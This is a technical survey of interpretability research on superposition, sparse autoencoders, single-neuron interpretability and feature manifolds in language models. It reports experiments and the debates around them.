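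Suppose that 100 neurons are connected to both "French" and "recipe", and that their average activation represents the AND of the two features. Five of these neurons are also connected to "question". A French recipe makes all 100 fire with strength 1, so the average is 1. A question in French that isn't about recipes makes only those five fire, so the average is 0.05 instead of 0. The same neurons also help compute many other ANDs. The error stays small as long as few features are active and any third feature is connected to only a small share of the neurons that a pair has in common.

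For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the number of neurons grows only as a power of $\log m$. If the input features overlap, the layer must first separate them, and the width rises to about $\sqrt m$ times logarithmic factors. This doesn't contradict Adler and Shavit, because the task is always the same and the vectors that read off the ANDs don't count toward the network's size.

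The construction is not a practical design. The logarithm is raised to the eighth power, which Shi and colleagues put at about 25 billion for a million features. The construction also connects each neuron to each input with probability $\log^2 m/\sqrt d$. For a million features and 4,096 neurons, this formula gives about 3, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

Adler and Shavit's construction can compute any chosen list of ANDs. It assigns each AND a random set of neurons and sends both of its inputs to those neurons. For $q$ ANDs it needs on the order of $\sqrt q\,\log q$ neurons, which is close to their lower limit. Because it makes no errors, any number of these layers can be stacked. But this holds only when at most two inputs are active. With $k$ active inputs, the number of neurons needed grows by a factor proportional to $k2^k\log m$, and $k2^k$ is 10,240 when $k = 10$.

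Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable. Finding "French and recipe" with a probe in a trained model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to compute this combination, let alone that it uses it.

### Do trained networks compute this way?

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues studied computation with overlapping features by training a small network to output the absolute values of its inputs. Computing each absolute value separately takes two ReLU neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, but the trained network used the same neurons for several features. When one neuron wrongly raised an unrelated output, another neuron pushed that output below zero, and a final ReLU set it to zero.

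Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the all-pairs task, typically with 100 inputs, three of them active, and 1,000 neurons to compute 4,950 ANDs. In the learned solution, unlike the sparse one that Hänni and colleagues designed, every neuron read every input, with a weight of either about 0.1 or about −0.25. For any pair of inputs, adding the outputs of the neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracting the outputs of the others, with suitable scaling, gives the AND. The inputs did not overlap in this experiment, so it tested only whether neurons could be shared. The solution began to break down at around ten active inputs.

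Researchers disagree about a slightly different toy model. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of which were zero at any one time. It did better than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the other 50, so it appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to something else in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The original network placed its inputs along random directions in a residual stream. Those directions were not quite perpendicular, so a little of each input leaked into the outputs for the others. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the setup is equivalent to training an ordinary network on the target

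$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx ,$$

where the matrix $M$ comes from the overlaps. The network could therefore lower its loss by fitting the extra linear term. When they set $M$ to zero, the advantage on sparse inputs vanished, and a network trained with $M$ lost it immediately when they continued training without $M$. Larger overlaps gave a larger advantage, up to a point. Shi and colleagues note that these curves come from single training runs, and a solution that Bhagat and colleagues built from $M$ alone reproduced only part of the advantage. Even so, the experiments make the original interpretation hard to defend.

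In a follow-up, *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the leakage and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, the network still learned half the functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. The fourth power penalizes large errors relatively more. An error of 1 on one feature and 0 on another gives a total loss of 1 in both cases, whereas an error of 0.8 on both features gives 1.28 with squared error but only 0.82 with the fourth power. Every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, gave the same kind of solution.

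The network gave each feature a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron was part of the codes for 10 to 12 features. To test whether these codes identified the features, the researchers took the activation strengths produced by one feature and placed them on another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the second feature's output was the strongest. Ignoring half the features would have made the loss 28 times as high. But the outputs were systematically too small, which limits how much an active feature leaks into the others.

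Heimersheim is an author of both papers, and their results are compatible. Small networks can learn to compute more functions than they have neurons, but the original model was poor evidence of this, and the outcome depends on the loss. Language models are usually trained on the logarithm of the probability they give the next token, which is neither of the losses tested here. There is some indirect evidence from language models. Hänni and colleagues needed extra layers to correct errors before they built up in a deep network. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which large language models seemed to correct errors in specific features after small changes to their activations.

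### How well the assumptions fit language

The worst-case theorems cover every combination of $k$ features, most of which never occur in text. A model that fails on those combinations loses little, so the $k^2$ requirement is probably too pessimistic. But the calculations for typical inputs may be too optimistic, because they treat the active features' directions as random. Features that occur together may have similar directions, as they did in the toy networks of Prieto and colleagues. That overlap can help with ordinary text but cause errors in unusual cases, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas in July", where a reader has to recognise Christmas without the usual support from December.

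Most of the guarantees also allow the same absolute error for strong and weak features, or assume that every active feature has a strength of exactly 1. An error of 0.1 hardly matters for a feature at strength 1 but can hide one at strength 0.05. Vompa reports that feature strengths in language models fall off steeply from the strongest to the weakest, and that decoders that subtract the strongest features first work well on features with this pattern. If a model needs its weak features, a single linear read-out may miss information that is still in the vector.

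All of these results also depend on the unknown value of $k$. A sentence about a French recipe might activate 20 features or several hundred, depending partly on what counts as a feature.

The search methods also require every feature's direction as an input. This is less of a problem inside a network, because training adjusts the later layers to the outputs of the earlier ones. But researchers have to estimate both the directions and the strengths of the features from activation vectors, and more than one set of directions can reproduce the same vectors accurately.

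## Evidence from trained language models: sparse dictionaries and single neurons

Researchers choose the features in a toy model and can look up the direction that training gave each one, but they must infer a language model's features from its weights and activation vectors. They can train a second network to express each activation vector as a combination of directions from a large dictionary, or they can study the model's own neurons. Much of the field moved away from neurons because so many seemed polysemantic, but in 2026 several groups reported that neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had thought.

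Both methods lead to claims of very different strength, which Shi and colleagues sort into six levels.

| Level | Claim about a feature |
|---|---|
| Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the activation vector |
| Accessibility | A decoder of a stated type recovers the feature's value to within a stated tolerance |
| Identification | A method has found the feature's own direction, apart from its sign and length |
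| Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation vector |
| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed route |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of interventions that nobody used to build it |

A result at one level of the table doesn't establish the levels above it. For example, steering along a direction can change behaviour even if the direction blends several of the network's features. Among the earlier results, the probe for plural subjects is evidence of accessibility, and the refusal direction is evidence of causal deployment. Anthropic's swap of "France" for "China" comes closer to showing mechanistic faithfulness, because one edit correctly changed the answers to several different questions.

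### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Peng and colleagues used to test their theory, have two parts. Given an activation vector $h$, the encoder decides how strongly each dictionary entry is active, and the decoder adds up the entries' directions:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = b_0 + \sum_i f_i\, u_i .$$

Here $e_i$ is the reading vector of entry $i$, $u_i$ is its direction, and the $b$'s are constants. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, collect the activation vectors from one layer, and train the SAE to minimise

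$$|h - \hat h|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,|u_i| .$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so the SAE learns to use few entries for each vector. Without this penalty, a dictionary with more entries than coordinates could reproduce every vector in infinitely many ways. The training uses no labels. Afterwards, people or other language models try to describe what the texts that activate an entry most strongly have in common. Researchers usually call the entries "features" too, but they still need to test whether the entries match the features that the network uses.

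The penalty also distorts the strengths that the SAE assigns to features. Suppose a single feature with strength $z$ is present, and the dictionary has an entry of length 1 in exactly that feature's direction. If the SAE assigns it strength $f$, minimising $(z-f)^2 + \lambda f$ gives $f = z - \lambda/2$, so the SAE underestimates every strength and ignores any feature weaker than $\lambda/2$.

An SAE can also have the right directions and still misjudge which features are active. Its encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU, which is a weak decoder, as shown in the previous section. Even an SAE with the three correct colour directions couldn't recover every pair of colours. To read red correctly alongside either green or blue, red's reading vector would have to be perpendicular to the green and blue directions, and in a plane only the zero vector is perpendicular to both.

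### Claude 3 Sonnet's 34 million entries

In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* broke down a layer of 512 neurons in a very small transformer into more than 4,000 dictionary entries. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then offering to customers. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model.

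| Entries in the dictionary | Dead entries | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

An entry counts as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The third dictionary had eight times as many entries as the second but only about four times as many live ones. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance of the activation vectors. The number of active entries depends on the penalty, and a larger $\lambda$ would have lowered it, so it isn't a reliable estimate of $k$, the number of features active at once.

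Many of the entries were easy to interpret. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the SAE only on text. Others responded to brain science, sarcasm, or security flaws in code, including abstract discussions of such flaws. To check these interpretations, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well each description fitted the text that activated the entry. A high rating is evidence that the entry represents the concept, because the entry's activity predicts that the concept is present, but the entry may not respond every time the concept appears.

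Steering provided stronger evidence. When the researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge entry at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Raising an entry for errors in code made the model report an error in code that had none. These results support causal deployment, at least in the sense that later layers respond to the directions in ways that match their descriptions. But ten times the highest normal value is far above what an ordinary prompt produces, so the bridge experiment is weaker evidence of what the entry does in normal use.

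The dictionaries were also far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. Roughly, a concept had its own entry if it appeared more often than once per $n$ tokens, where $n$ is the number of live entries. On that pattern, a dictionary would need around a billion live entries to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

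The model may represent the borough even if the dictionary has no entry for it. The SAE may describe the borough with several broader entries, such as "London" and "local government", or the borough's direction may be too weak to justify the sparsity penalty. The fact may also stay in the weights until a prompt requires it, in which case the vectors collected from ordinary text would rarely contain it.

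The compute needed to train a dictionary grows quickly with its size. For a model with 4,096 coordinates, an SAE with 34 million entries has about 275 billion weights, more than there are in many of the models researchers want to study.

### Where dictionaries go wrong

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists dead entries among the main failures of SAEs, along with duplicates, splitting, absorption, and instability between training runs. In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, one entry for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Such splitting might reveal real detail, but the number of entries for San Francisco also depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researchers choose.

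Absorption is a more serious problem because it makes an entry unreliable in a way that is hard to notice. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and "the word *short*" along (0, 1). The word "short" has both properties, so its vector is (1, 1). An SAE with one entry for each property needs a total activity of 2 to reproduce this vector. If the second entry instead points along (1, 1), it can reproduce the vector alone with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty favours the lower total activity, so the "starts with S" entry does not activate on "short". A researcher who looks only at the texts that activate the entry will see only words starting with S and conclude that it is a perfect detector. David Chanin and colleagues, who named the problem in 2024, found such gaps in entries for first letters.

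The dictionary also depends on the SAE's starting weights. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 entries on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that just 30% of the entries were shared. This is a problem for identification, since at most one of two conflicting dictionaries can be the network's own. But an entry that appears in only one run could still match a real feature. If the network has many more features than the dictionary has entries, two runs could learn different sets of the rarer features. That would fit the theory of Peng and colleagues, which predicts stability only for the most common features.

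The SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet failed to reconstruct up to 35% of the variance in the activation vectors. Some of this error could come from weak features. Templeton and colleagues rescaled the vectors so that their squared length averaged $d$, and set $\lambda$ to 5, so an isolated feature had to be stronger than 2.5 to register. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, about 230 perpendicular features just below that threshold would account for the missing 35%. However, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that a linear map from the original activation vector could predict about half of the error vector in the SAEs they studied. The error therefore has structure, and it isn't clear that a bigger dictionary would capture it.

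SAE reconstructions are poor functional substitutes for the original activations because they lose some information that the model uses. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million entries, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

Perhaps the most awkward result for SAEs is that versions whose directions could barely move from their random starting points during training scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests (Korznikov and colleagues, 2026, as reported by Shi and colleagues). The constrained SAEs scored 0.87 against 0.90 for fully trained ones on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with a few entries, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal edits. On artificial data with known features, ordinary SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only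 9% of the true features.

In high dimensions, a dictionary whose directions barely moved from their random starts may still have learned a good deal. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, almost 40 times the typical overlap of random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The result casts more doubt on the tests than on the dictionaries, because an interpretability score of 0.90 is weak evidence that a dictionary has found real features if mostly random directions score 0.87.

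### The return to neurons

An MLP neuron's input and output vectors are part of the model, so researchers don't need to train a second network to find them or ask whether the model really contains them. But researchers were discouraged because they couldn't say what most neurons did. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that only 5,203 of these explanations (1.7%) captured more than half of the variance in their neuron's activity.

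Dictionaries also seemed to give simpler explanations of particular behaviours. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that this advantage came from an unfair comparison. Earlier studies had compared SAE entries with the coordinates of the MLP's output, which are the axes of the residual stream and have no special role in the computation. The neurons' activations are computed one step earlier, by a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately, so their axes do matter to the computation.

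Arora and colleagues tested both on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the choice, kept the most important ones, and set all the others to their average activity. If $s$ is the model's preference for the correct verb, then

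$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{s(\text{kept neurons}) - s(\text{nothing kept})}{s(\text{whole model}) - s(\text{nothing kept})} .$$

Using neuron activations instead of MLP outputs cut the number of units needed by a factor of about 100. An SAE still did slightly better, but the usual method of estimating each unit's contribution is noisy in deep networks. With a better method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and the number of neurons needed was about the same as the number of SAE entries. Replacing those 200 neurons' activations with their averages removed almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

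This is good evidence for functional substitution, but on a narrow task. The averages came from similar sentences, so the averaged neurons could still supply everything the sentences share, and the 200 neurons had to carry only the difference between singular and plural sentences. The experiment also doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning, since a neuron that helps with verb agreement here could do something unrelated in a recipe.

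### "Already clean"

A public dispute began in October 2026 over whether neurons mix unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the cases that had convinced researchers, including some that Cammarata had helped discover.

The best known of these is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that pool tables also activate it, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't. The fox and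 the dobermann help distinguish the two descriptions of the neuron, because only "V shapes" gives a reason to expect it to respond to them differently.

A second classic case was a circuit in the same network, where a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. In 2020, Cammarata and Chris Olah interpreted this as the network storing the car feature in a form that later neurons could recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit with the form this interpretation requires.

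Early studies found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata attributes this to problems with the architecture, made worse by poor tools. With later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions were coarser, with one neuron covering many kinds of car where a larger network had separate neurons for each. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces networks to pack unrelated things together, which predicts that the smallest versions would have the most jumbled neurons.

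Cammarata proposes that when a neuron in a language model seems to respond to unrelated things, the cause is usually "recursive generalization", in which the neuron learns to detect additional, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

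The essay's headline estimate comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B and counts "poles" rather than neurons. Most recent models use gated neurons, which have two input vectors and compute

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(h \cdot w^{\mathrm{gate}})\,(h \cdot w^{\mathrm{up}}) ,$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor can make the result positive or negative, so the neuron adds either its output vector or the reverse of it. Each of these two poles can have its own meaning. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that another 7% have two related jobs, and that 2–4% are not yet understood.

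The 90% is a share of poles, not neurons. If the other 10% of poles all belonged to different neurons, only 80% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and even those could do unrelated things when positive and when negative.

### Testing neurons by what they do

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), measures what neurons respond to instead of relying on impressions. The team first tested how much of a neuron's activity matters. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that splits its MLPs into experts, they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of the influence came from activations above the 97th percentile of a neuron's activity or below the 3rd.

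They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its strong activations by these connections. Most neurons had either one such group or one that mattered far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used only that description to predict whether a passage would activate the neuron. Its predictions were 95% accurate, but the task was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. A vague description such as "places in the western United States" would separate passages about Colorado from random ones almost as well as "Colorado" would.

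In a more demanding simulation test, the researchers disabled a neuron, had the judge model predict its activity token by token from the description, and fed those predictions back into the network. In the high-activation range, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions therefore capture much of what a neuron contributes, which supports functional substitution for single neurons. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions fitted only to examples already seen would probably not predict the effect of new text this well.

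*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), written as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, interprets each neuron's output vector by the words it makes the model more likely to say. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John". An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

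Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts usually depended on many neurons, but those neurons tended to represent related concepts.

The 1% figure applies to what a neuron writes and can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%. A neuron that fires in ten unrelated contexts and writes "John" in all of them would pass this test easily. Interpreting a neuron's output through words could also miss a second contribution that isn't tied to any word.

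In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), single neurons steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Single neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The steering results support causal deployment and did not require training a dictionary.

### Objections, and where to draw the line

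According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and he still finds several of its examples polysemantic.

The definition can't be too loose, because a broad enough description will cover almost any set of inputs. "Pointed things" is a reasonable description of the InceptionV1 neuron, but "things with edges" would be useless. *NeuronScope* (2026) makes the opposite complaint to Cammarata's, arguing that forcing a single description on each neuron produces vague generalisations. It therefore splits a neuron's activity into several patterns. However, it assumes that many neurons respond to unrelated things, citing the 2022 toy-model paper.

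The other choice is how strong an activation must be to count. Cammarata says that including weaker activations tends to add related things. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026), however, reports that even neurons highly salient for one concept also responded to others, and that different concepts tended to occupy ranges of activation with little overlap. If so, a researcher who looks only at the top range will often find a single concept because the cut-off has removed the rest.

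The 92.2% result from Tigges and colleagues is the best argument for a high cut-off, since it suggests that the model works almost as well without the weak activations. But the average loss on ordinary text could rise only slightly even if the model completely lost a rare ability.

Thresholds also explain why the jump from 1.7% to 90% isn't a real comparison, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. The 1.7% is the share of neurons for which a short explanation captured more than half of the variance in activity, including weak activations. The 90% is the share of neurons with one main job in a different and much newer model. Cammarata's re-examination of GPT-2 XL, described in Hindustan Times, offers a fairer comparison. It found that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Since the 1.7% also came from GPT-2 XL, the whole increase to 70% must come from better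 tools and a different standard, but nobody has measured how much is due to each.

Nanda also objects that a partial understanding of a neuron makes it hard to guarantee a complete picture, which would hold even if the 90% figure were exactly right. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 3.3 million poles at two per neuron, so the 2–4% not yet understood amount to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. There are far more combinations. Descriptions of single neurons don't show what the neurons compute together, which only the circuit studies address.

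### What clean neurons imply about superposition

The dispute conflates three claims: that neurons mix unrelated things, that networks pack concepts arbitrarily, and that the residual stream carries more feature directions than it has dimensions. Most of the new evidence concerns the first claim. Among strong activations in recent models, mixtures of unrelated things now seem to be the exception, though the exact share depends on the thresholds.

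The evidence against arbitrary packing is also suggestive. Smaller versions of InceptionV1 had coarser neurons rather than neurons that mixed unrelated features, and the offshoots that Cammarata describes usually have some connection to the original. But a network can pack features by meaning and still use superposition, as the toy networks of Prieto and colleagues did.

The claim about the residual stream still holds, because neurons and the residual stream are different spaces. Each layer of Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons, enough to represent 25,600 features with one neuron each and no overlap. But the layer writes its results into a residual stream with only 5,120 dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors would overlap even if each neuron represented a single feature. This is also why the entries in Anthropic's dictionaries needn't resemble neurons. Templeton and colleagues found that for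 82% of their entries, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the entry.

Easily interpreted neurons don't prove that the residual stream is in superposition either, because several neurons can respond to different combinations of the same few features. If the stream represents "French" along (1, 0) and "recipe" along (0, 1), a layer could have separate neurons for French text, recipes, French recipes, and French text that isn't a recipe. All four would be easy to interpret, but the two features they read would still be perpendicular, so they would not be in superposition.

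Later layers can't recover every neuron's output separately. Suppose about 8% of Qwen3-32B's neurons are strongly active on a given token, as the figures from Tigges and colleagues might suggest. Halfway through the network, roughly 64,000 strong contributions would have gone into 5,120 coordinates. No decoder could work out 64,000 independent strengths from 5,120 numbers, even with a list of which neurons had fired. Either many neurons contribute to the same feature, or later layers never need most of the individual contributions. Counting neurons therefore overestimates the number of features in the stream.

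The output layer shows, without any dictionary, that the residual stream can have far more readable directions than dimensions. Qwen3-32B chooses among about 150,000 tokens by taking inner products with a single vector of 5,120 coordinates, and it can give any common token the highest score when the context calls for it, though usually only a few tokens compete at once. For the middle layers, neither sparse dictionaries nor single-neuron studies have measured how many features a decoder can recover from a single vector. Researchers choose the number of dictionary entries and developers choose the number of neurons, so neither number is a measurement of how many features are recoverable.

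## Curves, hierarchies and role bindings in representation space

Counting features treats each one as a separate direction and leaves out how they relate. Tuesday follows Monday, a sparrow is a kind of bird, and "dog bites man" differs from "man bites dog" only in who bites whom. A model needs relations like these, and some of them appear in the shape of its representations.

### Days on a circle

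Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for features that need more than one direction. They grouped sparse autoencoder entries that point in similar directions and examined the vectors that each group reconstructs. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group produced a circle of weekdays and another a circle of months, each in calendar order. Day number $n$ lies at roughly

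$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{7}\right).$$

A curve or surface along which a graded quantity varies in this way is a feature manifold.

The circle of days is a single feature with two coordinates. Latitude and longitude can be treated as separate features because they vary nearly independently. Dog breeds can too, because a dog usually has only one breed. Engels and colleagues call such cases reducible. The circle isn't reducible in either way, because each coordinate narrows the other down to at most two values and both are usually nonzero.

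The circle makes it easy to add days because the week wraps around without any special rule. If Monday is at 0 degrees and each day is a step of about 51.4 degrees, Saturday is at 257.1. Moving four days ahead adds 205.7 degrees, which gives 462.9. Subtracting a full turn leaves 102.9, which is Wednesday.

Turning by a fixed angle is a linear map. If the number of days to add varies, a network can place it on a circle too and use the formulas

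$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b, \qquad \sin(a+b) = \sin a\cos b + \cos a\sin b .$$

These formulas need products, which the gated neurons of recent models can supply because each one multiplies two inner products.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the point on the circle to a different starting day and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the model toward the new answer almost as much as swapping the whole vector did. The circle therefore carries the starting day, but the experiment doesn't show that the model adds days by rotating it. GPT-2 has the same circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly.

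### Llama adds in base ten

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B computes which month is six months after August by adding 6 + 8 = 14, since August is the eighth month, and then converting 14 into February. It does the addition on several circles at once, with periods that suit decimal numbers, rather than on a circle of twelve months.

| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Sum, less full turns | Numbers that fit |
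|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | Even numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, … |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 4, 14, 24, 34, … |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 14, 34, 54, … |

Circles with periods of 50 and 100 can separate the remaining candidates. The period-100 circle alone could distinguish all these numbers, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, whereas they are on opposite sides of the period-2 circle. When Feucht and colleagues silenced the two neurons for odd and even sums, probability shifted to neighbouring answers.

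The best evidence comes from patching at layer 18. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation vector from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months, yet they produced different numbers after patching.

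Most of this computation happens in 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. On questions about dates and times, each of about 17 of the 28 neurons reads one number with one of its two input vectors and the second number with the other, then multiplies the results.

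This is compatible with the earlier experiment. The circle of months represents the starting month at the position of the word "August", while a circle for the answer appears at the last position only around layers 22 to 25, after the addition. The full mechanism is known in only one model. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) had already found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as helices, which combine circles with steady movement along a line, and add by combining angles.

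### Counting characters along a curve

To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a language model has to track how many characters the current line contains, even though it receives only tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

The average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of the variance among them. A linear probe still explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, so a good linear fit does not show that the vectors lie on a straight line.

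The curve is a compromise between placing the counts on a straight line and giving each count its own perpendicular direction. It keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable with vectors of similar length. A straight line would give poor resolution because, with equal spacing from zero, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and transformers remove differences in length by rescaling their vectors before most computations. Separate perpendicular directions would take 150 dimensions.

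The curve also makes comparison easier. An attention head compares the current count $i$ with the line width $k$ by taking an inner product. If the counts and widths are represented along a straight line, the result is proportional to $i \times k$, which keeps rising as the line of text fills up and has no peak near the end. If they are represented on two circles, the result is the cosine of the angle between the two positions, which peaks when they match. Rotating one circle by a small angle moves the peak to just before the end of the line of text.

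Several attention heads do something similar with the real curves. Before a head applies its weights, the directions for matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the similarity is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. Each head uses a different offset, because a single head would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters. When the researchers replaced the count within the six-dimensional space and left the rest of the vector unchanged, the model's line-break predictions changed.

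### Distance along the curve

If related values have similar vectors, distances in representation space might reflect distances between concepts. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give conditions under which they do. Suppose that the cosine between the unit vectors $u$ and $v$ for two nearby values depends only on the distance $\delta$ between those values, as $g(\delta^2)$, and falls as $\delta$ grows. Since $g(0) = 1$,

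$$|u - v|^2 = 2 - 2g(\delta^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,\delta^2 .$$

A short step along the curve is therefore proportional to the step between the concepts. Adding up many short steps gives

$$\text{length along the curve} = \sqrt{-2g'(0)} \times \text{distance between the concepts} .$$

The straight-line distance between faraway points has no such meaning. It could be short simply because the curve bends back on itself.

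Modell and colleagues tested the theory on dates and colours in an OpenAI embedding model and on twentieth-century years in GPT-2. For dates, distance along the curve correlated with distance in the calendar at 0.97. The fit for colours was weaker. The years were in almost perfect order, but recent ones were farther apart than calendar distance would predict. The correlation was 0.99 when the researchers instead used the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2.

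That second fit is weaker support for the theory, because almost any smooth curve would fit after some rescaling of the concept. The test is most informative when researchers choose the scale in advance, as with dates. Still, the logarithmic scale suggests that GPT-2 distinguishes recent years more finely. Researchers also have to propose a distance to use the method, which would be hard for a concept such as emotion.

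### How dictionaries cut curves into pieces

A sparse autoencoder builds every vector from a fixed set of directions, so it has to approximate a curve. Its sparsity penalty favours covering the curve in pieces, with different dictionary entries for different parts. For example, reconstructing a point on a circle of radius 1 takes a total activity of 1.41 if the point lies halfway between two perpendicular entries, but only 1 if a single entry points straight at it.

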